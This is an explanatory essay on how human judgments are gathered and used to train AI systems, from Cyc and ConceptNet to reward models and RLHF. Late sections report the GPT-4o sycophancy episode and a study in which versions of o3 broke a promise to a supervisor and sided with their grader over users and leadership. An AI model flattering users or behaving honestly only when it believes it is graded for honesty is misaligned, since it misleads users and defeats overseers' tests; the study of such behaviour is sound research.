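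In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply takes 356 words and the other 53. An annotator could prefer either without being mistaken. Other disagreements came from requests with more than one sensible interpretation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) surveys earlier research and similarly attributes disagreement to ambiguity and differing values as well as to noise. Preferences also differ between countries and social groups, so removing minority answers can remove a group's views.

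Sometimes the question itself causes the disagreement. Two annotators may agree on how helpful and how safe each reply is but disagree about which reply is better, because one puts safety first and the other puts helpfulness first. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety.

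No single policy suits all these cases. A developer has good reason to correct a vote for a wrong sum, but little reason to overrule a preference for short answers. A three-to-one vote doesn't show which kind of disagreement occurred, so the developer needs other evidence, such as the annotators' reasons or separate ratings for each quality.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. One version represents this range with an average and a spread. A reply that everyone finds mediocre can have the same average as one that people either love or hate, but the second should have a much wider spread.

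They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. A detailed answer to a dangerous request does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so it should get a wide spread of scores. When the two kinds of data were combined, differences between replies explained only 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 percent for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone. The drop showed that people's choices also depended on information the model did not have.

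The spread also helped with safety. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25.1 percent of the time. One distributional model did worse, at 32.1 percent, when it ranked replies by their average score. When it ranked them by the low end of their range of scores, the figure fell to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2 percent, slightly below the standard model's 68.2 percent.

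The researchers had created that disagreement by merging two sets of instructions. Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether reward models could recognise disagreement that arose naturally in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Standard models favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even after training on every individual vote. On a test equivalent to seeing two pairs of replies and picking the one annotators had disagreed about, they did slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models were right about 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2. One distributional model also predicted preferences as accurately as the standard ones, but it would still miss many disputes.

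Another difficulty is that comparisons alone do not determine the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper solves this by also asking whether each reply clears a low bar and a high bar, set at, for example, 0 and 1. If 98 percent of judgments put a reply above the low bar and 84 percent put it above the high one, its average is about 2 and its spread about 1. If the figures are 84 and 69 percent, the average is still about 2 but the spread is about 2.

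With this addition, models trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4 and 82.1 percent on a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7 percent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The ordinary model did not have the extra judgments, which came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from the additional information rather than from representing disagreement better. On a second test, the version with the largest gain scored 56.3 percent, below the ordinary model's 59.3 percent.

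In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models and weight them so that the weighted share of models preferring a reply matches the share of people who prefer it. In the joke example, giving 60 percent of the weight to a model that ranks the replies A, B, C and 40 percent to one that ranks them B, C, A would reproduce every percentage that the single score got wrong.

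On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the recorded votes better than any single model that always picks one side could. That is a fairly low bar, since such a model cannot reproduce a 60–40 split, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict a probability of 60 percent. The models in an ensemble may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues add that on very contentious questions a neutral answer may be better than one that takes a side.

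These methods work best with each annotator's own answer, which public datasets often omit. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined judgments, and HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual answers with the help of the datasets' creators.

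## Whose judgments were collected

Open Mind's founders assumed that every ordinary person has the common sense that machines need. If so, it hardly matters who contributes, because any few thousand adults would supply much the same facts. But if people differ in what they find obvious, the common sense a project collects depends on who takes part.

### How much common sense people share

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania tested this assumption in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense* (2024). They assembled 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as common sense. The claims came from ConceptNet, ATOMIC (a crowdsourced collection about everyday events), news articles, political campaign emails, aphorisms in books, and online participants. The researchers recruited 2,046 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each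 person rated 50 claims, which gave about 23 ratings per claim. For each claim, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

Whiting and Watts reasoned that a claim is common sense only if people agree about it and also know that they agree. They combined the two conditions in one score:

```
consensus         = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|
awareness         = share who correctly predict the majority's answer
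commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)
```

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. This gives the statement a consensus of 73 percent, an awareness of 95 percent and an overall score of 83 percent. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so that statement's consensus is 14 percent.

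Plainly worded facts about the physical world scored highest. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge in Humans and Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports that statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher on average than statements of opinion. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's 2024 slides on the original study, lists technology, natural science and geography among the most commonsensical subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the least. People consistently overestimate how many others share a religious belief, according to CSSLab's *How "Common" Is Common Sense?*

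Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs a group holds in common by looking for groups of people who gave the same answers to the same claims. Nobody had rated all 4,407 claims, so they trained a model to predict the missing answers, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains. In a sample of 50 claims, the largest group that shared a quarter of the beliefs contained only about 8 percent of the people, and almost nobody shared half of them.

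The 8 percent is less damaging to Open Mind than it sounds, because the 50 claims ranged from the obvious to the contested, and agreement on a whole set of claims is much rarer than agreement on each one. If 90 percent of people gave the usual answer to each of 12 claims, independently, only 28 percent would give it to all 12. A database only needs most people to accept each statement. The study also provides some support for Open Mind's method, because claims that people supplied when asked directly for common sense scored higher than claims that people used to support an argument.

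The study does undermine the case for relying on one person per statement. Everyone finds some claims obvious that other people reject, and can't easily tell which ones they are. Many of Open Mind's statements had a single author and no reviewer.

Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and political leaning did not significantly affect how commonsensical a person was, but skill at reading other people did. A project that recruited only graduates might therefore lose less than expected. However, everyone in the sample lived in the United States, so the study cannot show how much common sense differs between countries.

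### The same test for language models

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the two questions. They scored each model as if it were another participant, by how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 percent of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

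A low score does not necessarily mean a model lacked knowledge. Claude 3 Opus lost a point because it disagreed that 80 percent of success is showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Humans also had a small advantage because their own votes determined the majority, but Nguyen and colleagues found much the same results with a scoring method meant to correct for this.

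The researchers also treated each model as a whole population, so that a 70 percent chance of answering "yes" stood for 70 people in 100 saying yes. They compared how commonsensical each claim was to the simulated population and to the real one. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o only 0.13, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Many of the models were almost certain of every answer. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, since it rewards a model for settling on one favoured reply.

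The models that people rated higher did not clearly share more of people's common sense. Among 24 models with ratings from the chatbot arena, the correlation between rating and commonsensicality was 0.22, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong.

### Cyc's staff and "consensus reality"

Cyc did not sample the public. In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam, a British scholar of gender and technology, argued that its assertions read as if they came from nobody in particular, but came from a small group of educated American professionals, most of them men. By default, Cyc treated its builders' beliefs as knowledge about the world. It could also represent the views of people who disagreed, but only as those people's beliefs.

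Adam objected to the specialist's authority more than to the accuracy of the assertions. The specialist's colleagues may all accept each assertion, so nobody in the office would notice that it was a point of view. She also objected that a database of statements favours knowledge that people can put into words, and so leaves out much practical skill, including looking after other people, which has traditionally been women's work.

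Lenat answered that everyone shares a large body of knowledge, which he called consensus reality. His examples in 1995 included that you have to be awake to eat, that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Cyc's staff could "safely assume" that people already knew such things, and a more varied staff would probably have written them the same way. Where views vary, Cyc could give each its own context, as it did for a young child's idea of physics and for stories about vampires.

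Both have a point, but about different parts of the database. By 1995 nearly all daily work went into specialised contexts, and Lenat listed a wedding, an office, a camping trip, a business meeting, driving a car, shopping in a supermarket and a company's personnel department. The list covers professional life in Texas fairly well. Weddings vary, though, and a writer who has attended only one kind may not realise that the context needs a narrower name. Whiting and Watts similarly found that people agreed more about the physical world than about social life. But their survey contained no assertions from Cyc, so it does not measure how much of Cyc other people would reject.

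### Open Mind's unknown volunteers

Anyone who could write English and use a web browser could contribute to Open Mind, so its contributors were presumably more varied than Cyc's staff. Havasi and colleagues counted 14,000 registered English-language contributors by 2007, but the project's main papers do not break them down by age, sex, country or occupation. Early contributors were probably younger, better educated and more interested in computers than average, since they had come across an MIT website about artificial intelligence and stayed to type in facts, but the data cannot confirm this guess.

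The sister sites reached people the English site could not. The Federal University of São Carlos set up the Brazilian site in 2005, and within about two years it had collected more than 160,000 statements in Portuguese. GlobalMind, which followed in 2006, collected statements in Korean, Japanese and Chinese, and encouraged users to translate statements between these languages and English. Once a statement is translated, people in another country can reject it. To take an invented example, "People eat rice for breakfast" is ordinary in Japan but odd in France.

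Havasi and colleagues hoped that the combined collections would reveal cultural differences. But they also designed ConceptNet to hold several languages in one database, and a program that ignores a statement's language will treat a local habit as universal. Language is also a poor label for culture, because a statement in English could come from Ohio, Lagos or Delhi, and one in Portuguese from Brazil or Portugal.

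### Stereotypes in ConceptNet

*Lawyers Are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is named after a link in ConceptNet between "lawyer" and "dishonest". Another link gave brainwashing as a use of churches. To find out how common such links were, the researchers listed 329 words for groups of people, covering nationality and ethnic origin, religion, gender and profession. They extracted more than 100,000 links containing those words from ConceptNet 5.7 and turned each into a sentence.

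Two programs then classified the sentences. One measured sentiment, meaning whether the wording was positive or negative, and the other measured regard, meaning whether the sentence made the group look good or bad. The researchers hid the group's name from both programs so that the programs' biases about it would not affect the result. The sentiment program marked 4.5 percent of the sentences as positive or negative, and the regard program marked 3.4 percent. Positive and negative sentences both count as overgeneralisation, because "British people are brilliant" also attributes one quality to everyone in a group.

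Groups varied widely around these averages. For some, up to 17 percent of the links showed negative regard, and for others up to 30 percent showed positive sentiment. The number of links per group ranged from none to thousands. The same test on GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites, gave 36.5 percent for sentiment and 38.6 percent for regard. Volunteers who set out to record facts evidently produced far fewer loaded statements than people writing web pages for other reasons.

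The percentages are rough. Human judges also labelled a sample of 3,000 links. They considered only 53 percent of the links that the sentiment program marked as prejudiced to be so, and the program found 26 percent of the links they identified as prejudiced. The sentiment program marked about half as many links as the judges did, while the regard program marked about twice as many. The judges did not agree closely with one another either, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.38. Some negative links may also accurately describe a group's circumstances.

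Even a small share of such links can affect another system that learns from them. Mehrabi and colleagues tested COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to generate new everyday facts. One of its outputs gave "mexican" as a cause of poverty. On average, about 25 percent of its statements about religious groups showed negative regard. The model had also learned from ordinary text before its training on ConceptNet, so the volunteers may not be responsible for all of this.

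Mehrabi and colleagues then removed every link that either program marked as positive or negative and retrained COMeT on the rest. Human judges rated 60.5 percent of the retrained model's statements as neutral, up from 55.8 percent, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent. The filter presumably removed useful facts as well as prejudices.

ConceptNet's maintainers had worked on the problem for some years. In 2017 they filtered out harmful statements from "disruptive or confused" Open Mind contributors. Some of these statements had been filtered out before but returned when changes to the database stopped the earlier filters from working. The maintainers also adjusted ConceptNet's word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent how words relate, to reduce stereotypes. Speer, Chin and colleagues describe the result in *ConceptNet Numberbatch* as less prejudiced than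 two widely used alternatives. The vectors also did well in an outside test of how fairly they treated nationalities and religions, but the maintainers conceded that such adjustments could not solve the problem.

Speer announced further filtering in 2020, with version 5.8. KMWorld's *ConceptNet Continues to Improve Natural Language Understanding in Latest Update* reports that the developers removed Wiktionary entries that brought in hateful terms without their context. A dictionary can reasonably define a slur and mark it as offensive, but a link between two words does not carry that warning. Mehrabi and colleagues tested the previous version, so their figures do not reflect these changes.

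### Why repetition does not remove a shared stereotype

When visitors listed the parts of a car, repetition was a good sign of quality because few of them made the same mistake. It is a less reliable sign for stereotypes, because people learn these mistakes from one another, and contributors who have never met repeat them in much the same words.

In that case, adding contributors makes errors more likely. Suppose 60 percent of the people a project could recruit believe a false statement about some group. A contributor picked at random will endorse it 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 contributors about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. The larger crowd gives a more reliable measurement of what the population believes, but the project's goal was to find out what is true.

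ConceptNet's early score mostly counted repeated entries, so a statement could score highly without majority support. People who disagreed with a statement usually entered nothing, since few would think to type "lawyers are not especially dishonest". If one in a hundred of Open Mind's 14,000 contributors had entered the same stereotype, it would have scored 140 points, more than even "Dogs are a kind of animal".

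Recruiting more widely helps if the new people do not hold the stereotype and the project asks them about it. Members of the stereotyped group are obvious candidates. A project could also record the stereotype as something that people believe, the way Cyc attributes beliefs to their holders. A program that reads novels needs a record that lawyers have a reputation for dishonesty, but it will make mistakes if it treats that reputation as a fact about lawyers.

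### The people who trained InstructGPT

The same problem takes a different form in RLHF, because a preference cannot be false in the way a stereotype can. A reward model trained on one group's preferences may predict them perfectly and still serve other groups badly.

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed InstructGPT's annotators anonymously, and 19 of about 40 replied. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Twenty-two percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. This small group did not resemble the population of any country or the chatbot's future users. Almost all of the training data was in English. The annotators followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who had selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments.

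The researchers tested whether the choice of individuals mattered by dividing the annotators into five groups, training reward models on four and trying to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for annotators whose choices were in the training data. Replacing one contractor with another hired in the same way therefore makes little difference. The test did not measure how well the models would predict the choices of people the company would never have hired.

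### Whose opinions tuned models reflect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 social groups. Models trained only on text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All of the models poorly represented some groups, including people over 65 and widows. One tuned model approved of President Biden's performance with more than 99 percent probability, although the public was divided.

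The shift roughly matches what OpenAI had disclosed about its annotators, who were mostly young graduates. But tuning also depended on the company's guidelines and its choice of requests, so the match does not show that the annotators caused the shift. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and later research found that models often answer differently when the questions are open-ended.

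A similar study at Anthropic in 2023 used 2,556 questions from international surveys. The company's model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to the opinions of the people who speak that language.

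### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two later datasets were meant to include a wider range of people. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. The British and American participants included samples matched to each country's census. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can check whose preferences a model is learning, which they could not do with Open Mind's data.

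PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, and their choices differed by age. People over 55 were more likely to ask about elections and travel, while those under 25 asked more about relationships and finding work. Rankings of the models also varied between regions. A developer who recruits only young people will therefore miss some questions and some opinions about the answers. PRISM's sample is also limited, since its participants all wrote in English and came from a website for paid research.

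Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta and several universities released in 2025, began with a survey of 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team compared these people's preferences with the replies of 21 models and found that the preferences varied far more than the replies.

Recruitment alone cannot capture a view that none of the model's replies express. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far away from ageing parents, and every reply puts the user's career first. An annotator who thinks duty to parents comes first cannot show this by choosing among the replies. That annotator, and any others recruited who share the view, will pick the clearest or kindest reply, and the data will look as if everyone had agreed.

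The researchers addressed this by prompting the model to write replies that express different values. They found that this alone made it much easier to learn what different people wanted. The resulting dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons in five languages. For some requests, at least ten people judged the same replies, so methods designed to preserve disagreement can detect it.

Neither dataset alone proves that wider recruitment changes how a finished model behaves. A study that Dalia Ali and colleagues published in November 2025 gives more direct evidence. They collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. When the researchers trained separate models on the ratings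 of different social groups, the models also behaved differently.

The choice of annotators can therefore make a difference, but the study also found large effects from decisions unrelated to recruitment. Keeping the raters' disagreements reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than taking the majority's view, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22 percent more than a yes-or-no question. A developer who recruits a varied group and then averages its answers may lose much of the benefit of recruiting it. Such effects are also easier to show when training on one group at a time than when adding a few hundred new people to a very large existing dataset.

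### When expertise matters more

For questions with a right answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is correct, developers are right to prefer specialists to a representative sample of the public. Most people would be guessing, and the majority might well choose a wrong answer that was stated confidently.

Many requests combine a technical question with a personal one. An oncologist can judge whether a reply correctly states that a treatment adds three months of life on average and causes severe nausea. But oncologists have no special authority on whether the reply should encourage the patient to accept that tradeoff, and they may bring their own habits to the question. A developer could ask specialists whether the reply is accurate and ask a wider group, including patients, whether it is considerate and leaves the decision to the right person.

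HealthBench's physicians had practised in 60 countries, which matters because good medical advice depends on which drugs, tests and hospitals are available. But physicians everywhere are highly educated and mostly well paid. If developers replace general annotators with specialists for every kind of question, the judges will be better at catching errors but less like the people who use the models.

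## How the collected judgments were used

The older projects stored what contributors told them, and programs searched the stored statements when somebody asked a question. RLHF uses people's judgments to build a scoring system, called a reward model, and then trains another model to score as highly as it can. Errors in a reward model are more dangerous than errors in a database, because training favours any answer that scores highly, even when the high score is a mistake. A database error does harm only when a program happens to use it.

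### Reasoning from stored sentences

In 2002 Singh used Open Mind's approach to build a small search engine. He had noticed that people new to search engines describe their problem, typing "My cat is sick" instead of searching for a vet. His program, REFORMULATOR, rewrites the problem as a useful search. It matches grammatical patterns in English sentences without first translating the sentences into logic.

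In Singh's example, the program starts with seven sentences. One is the query. The others state that the user is a person, that people care about their pets, that a cat is a kind of pet and a kind of animal, that a veterinarian is a kind of person, and that a veterinarian helps sick animals. The program also has eight rules for making new sentences out of old ones, and it applies them until it reaches an action:

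1. People care about their pets and the user is a person, so "I care about my pets".
2. Someone who cares about a thing wants it to be healthy, so "I want my pets to be healthy".
3. A cat is a kind of pet, so "My cat is sick" becomes "My pet is sick".
4. A veterinarian helps sick pets. One rule changes "helps" to "heals" and another changes "heals" to "makes healthy", so "A veterinarian makes sick pets healthy".
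5. The user has a sick pet, wants a healthy one, and a veterinarian can turn one into the other, so "I want to call a veterinarian".
6. A veterinarian is a person, and calling a person is a concrete action, so the program searches for "call a veterinarian".

The published chain has a gap at the fourth step, where "sick animals" becomes "sick pets" although none of the eight rules allows the change. The rules can also produce false statements. The one used in the third step would turn "A cat can climb trees" into "A pet can climb trees", which is false for pets such as goldfish.

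If a volunteer had also entered "A plumber helps sick pets", REFORMULATOR could have advised the cat's owner to call a plumber. The error would not have affected searches about burst pipes or lost keys. Anyone who read the chain of steps could have found the bad sentence and deleted it. Singh listed this readable record as one of the method's advantages.

Cyc reasons in a similar way from formal assertions. By 1995 Lenat had a prototype that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. He also expected Cyc to catch typing errors that produce a real word. For example, someone who writes that Huck likes to "rest his bare toes on the warm rough wooden sock" probably meant "dock". A program that relied on word statistics could easily miss the error, because "socks" and "toes" often appear together.

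Cyc weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, but it does not try to derive everything that follows from its assertions, because Lenat's team gave up completeness for speed and a more expressive language. It stores many of its conclusions, and by 1995 it held millions of them besides the million axioms that people had written. Correcting a false assertion may therefore also mean finding the conclusions derived from it. Even so, a false assertion usually causes a mistake like the wet streets of Vienna, which a specialist can trace and repair.

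### Guessing missing facts with AnalogySpace

Open Mind's volunteers had left many gaps that deduction could not fill. In *AnalogySpace*, Speer, Havasi and Lieberman (2008) developed the statistical method that Open Mind Commons used to suggest new facts to visitors. They arranged ConceptNet as a large table, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, such as "has fur" or "is part of a car". The number in each cell is positive if people have said that the concept has the feature, negative if they have denied it, and zero if nobody has said anything.

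The method then uses singular value decomposition, a form of matrix factorisation, to find broad patterns in the table. It represents each concept and each feature as a short list of numbers, 50 in the researchers' tests, chosen so that multiplying the lists together reproduces the table as closely as possible. Fifty numbers cannot capture every detail, so the method loses some of the differences between similar concepts, and this fills some of the empty cells.

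A tiny version shows the effect. The collection records four facts about dogs but only three about cats, and the method keeps only the single strongest pattern:

| | is a pet | has fur | has a tail | has four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, as entered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, as entered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, reconstructed | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| Cat, reconstructed | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

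The cat's last cell has risen from 0 to 0.49, so the program would predict that a cat has four legs. On the real data, the strongest pattern separated things people want, such as love and vacations, from things they don't want, such as slavery and losing their keys, though nobody had programmed it to make that distinction.

Forty students and recent graduates rated statements from several sources without knowing where each came from. Speer and colleagues' new guesses averaged 87.5 on a scale where random combinations scored 0 and volunteers' statements scored 100.

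A single false entry does even less damage here than in REFORMULATOR, because it fits no wider pattern and the method mostly smooths it away. The researchers used this effect to find errors, including the entry "Books taste good". But smoothing can also make a true exception, such as a bird that cannot fly, look as doubtful as a mistake. A stereotype that volunteers have attached to several similar professions would look well supported, and the program might extend it to other professions.

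### Why training finds the mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers sensibly but gives the remaining one, a confident falsehood, a higher score than any good answer. A user who receives one random answer has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a falsehood. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance is 63 percent. With 5,000 answers, it is over 99 percent.

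Best-of-n sampling generates many answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning gradually achieves a similar result by making high-scoring answers more common. Both methods can favor bad answers that the reward model overrates, even if it scores nearly all answers accurately.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion adjustable settings, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion settings, were trained on most of those labels. The researchers then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them, and used the large reward model to check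 whether the answers had really improved.

They measured how far the system had moved from its starting point by a distance, d, which is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the distance depends only on the number of answers:

```
d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )
```

Two formulas fitted the true reward, meaning the large model's score relative to the starting system:

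```
Best-of-n sampling:       true reward = d × (α − β × d)
Reinforcement learning:   true reward = d × (α − β × log d)
```

The constant α describes how much each step helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for best-of-n sampling gives:

| Distance d | True reward, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
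| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5. By d = 10, the selected answers are no better on average than the ones the system gave at the start. In the experiments, the small model's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

These constants are optimistic. Reaching d = 5 would require generating about 200 billion answers to every question, while Gao and colleagues generated at most 60,000, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2. With a worse reward model (β = 0.2), the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the maximum gain is half as large. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

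A reward model's scores can contain two kinds of error. The first is random noise, which makes some answers score higher than they deserve. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores four points above average can be expected to be only two points better than average, but a higher score still indicates a better answer. Quality falls as scores rise only with the second kind of error, which grows as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers are better. It keeps giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

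Larger reward models had smaller β values. More comparisons generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting version had only the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β × d × log k to the true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which they did not test.

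### What later work changed

Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

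Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of additional comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Under the formula alone, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some of their tests, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the results clearly rule out gains in direct proportion to the data.

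Their result also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop training early, because the data cannot support a large departure from the starting model. Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models can reduce the damage, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that this does not eliminate it.

All three studies used AI models in place of human judges. They measured how a reward model's ratings differ from its judge's, but did not cover cases where the judge is wrong.

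### Flattery learned from approval

People often like to hear that they are right. If they favor answers that agree with them, a chatbot trained with a reward model can learn to flatter them, even when the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

This happened on a large scale in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

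The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released the update. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the company had added to training, and users who enjoy flattery will reward it in a trial too.

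Users who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer were giving honest feedback, and the ratings were evidently useful for finding answers that had gone wrong. The ratings became harmful when training pushed the model towards whatever earned approval. OpenAI later added tests for flattery and decided that personality problems could block a release.

### Models that aim at the grader

A chatbot can learn to flatter as a habit, without any idea of who rewards it. A more capable model could also work out what its grader wants and aim for that. During training, such a model would be hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

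*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were reversed. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader are affecting what they do. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

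They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
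|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A model like this may behave honestly in every honesty test and stop doing so when it concludes that nobody is grading for honesty.

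The gap might exist only because later versions absorb documents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and had different authorities disagree. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When two of those other authorities disagreed with each other, the models' preferences changed much less. The trend was clear in the average of 14 tests but weak or uncertain in some of them.

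This run was meant to improve o3's capabilities, and the documents described an automatic grader, so the study is better evidence about training towards a score than about training on human comparisons. But a reward model's score creates the same incentive. None of the older projects could have had this problem, because no program was rewarded for predicting what Cyc's specialists or Open Mind's volunteers wanted to hear.

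### AI feedback and written constitutions

Developers increasingly have AI models write and judge training examples, while people supply the standards as rubrics or written principles. Some companies publish long statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Anthropic turned the constitution into training data. The researchers divided it into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult ethical problem. Claude then wrote an answer, reread it next to the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better. The rewriting mattered most, since a model trained without it misbehaved in 19 percent of test cases, compared with about 1 percent for the full procedure.

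AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, but it replaces the annotators' errors with the judging model's. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected good examples of conduct in ethical dilemmas with their existing preference model than with a language model given specific instructions. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. Anthropic has also tested AI agents that propose alignment training, and cautions that the tests used to judge the results are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

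Principles written by a company's staff resemble Cyc's assertions, since in both cases a small group of paid people writes general statements meant to cover far more situations than anyone could list. Outsiders can read a published constitution and object to it, which partly meets Lenat and Marcus's demand for principles that people can inspect. Alison Adam's complaint about Cyc's unnoticed points of view also applies to these principles.

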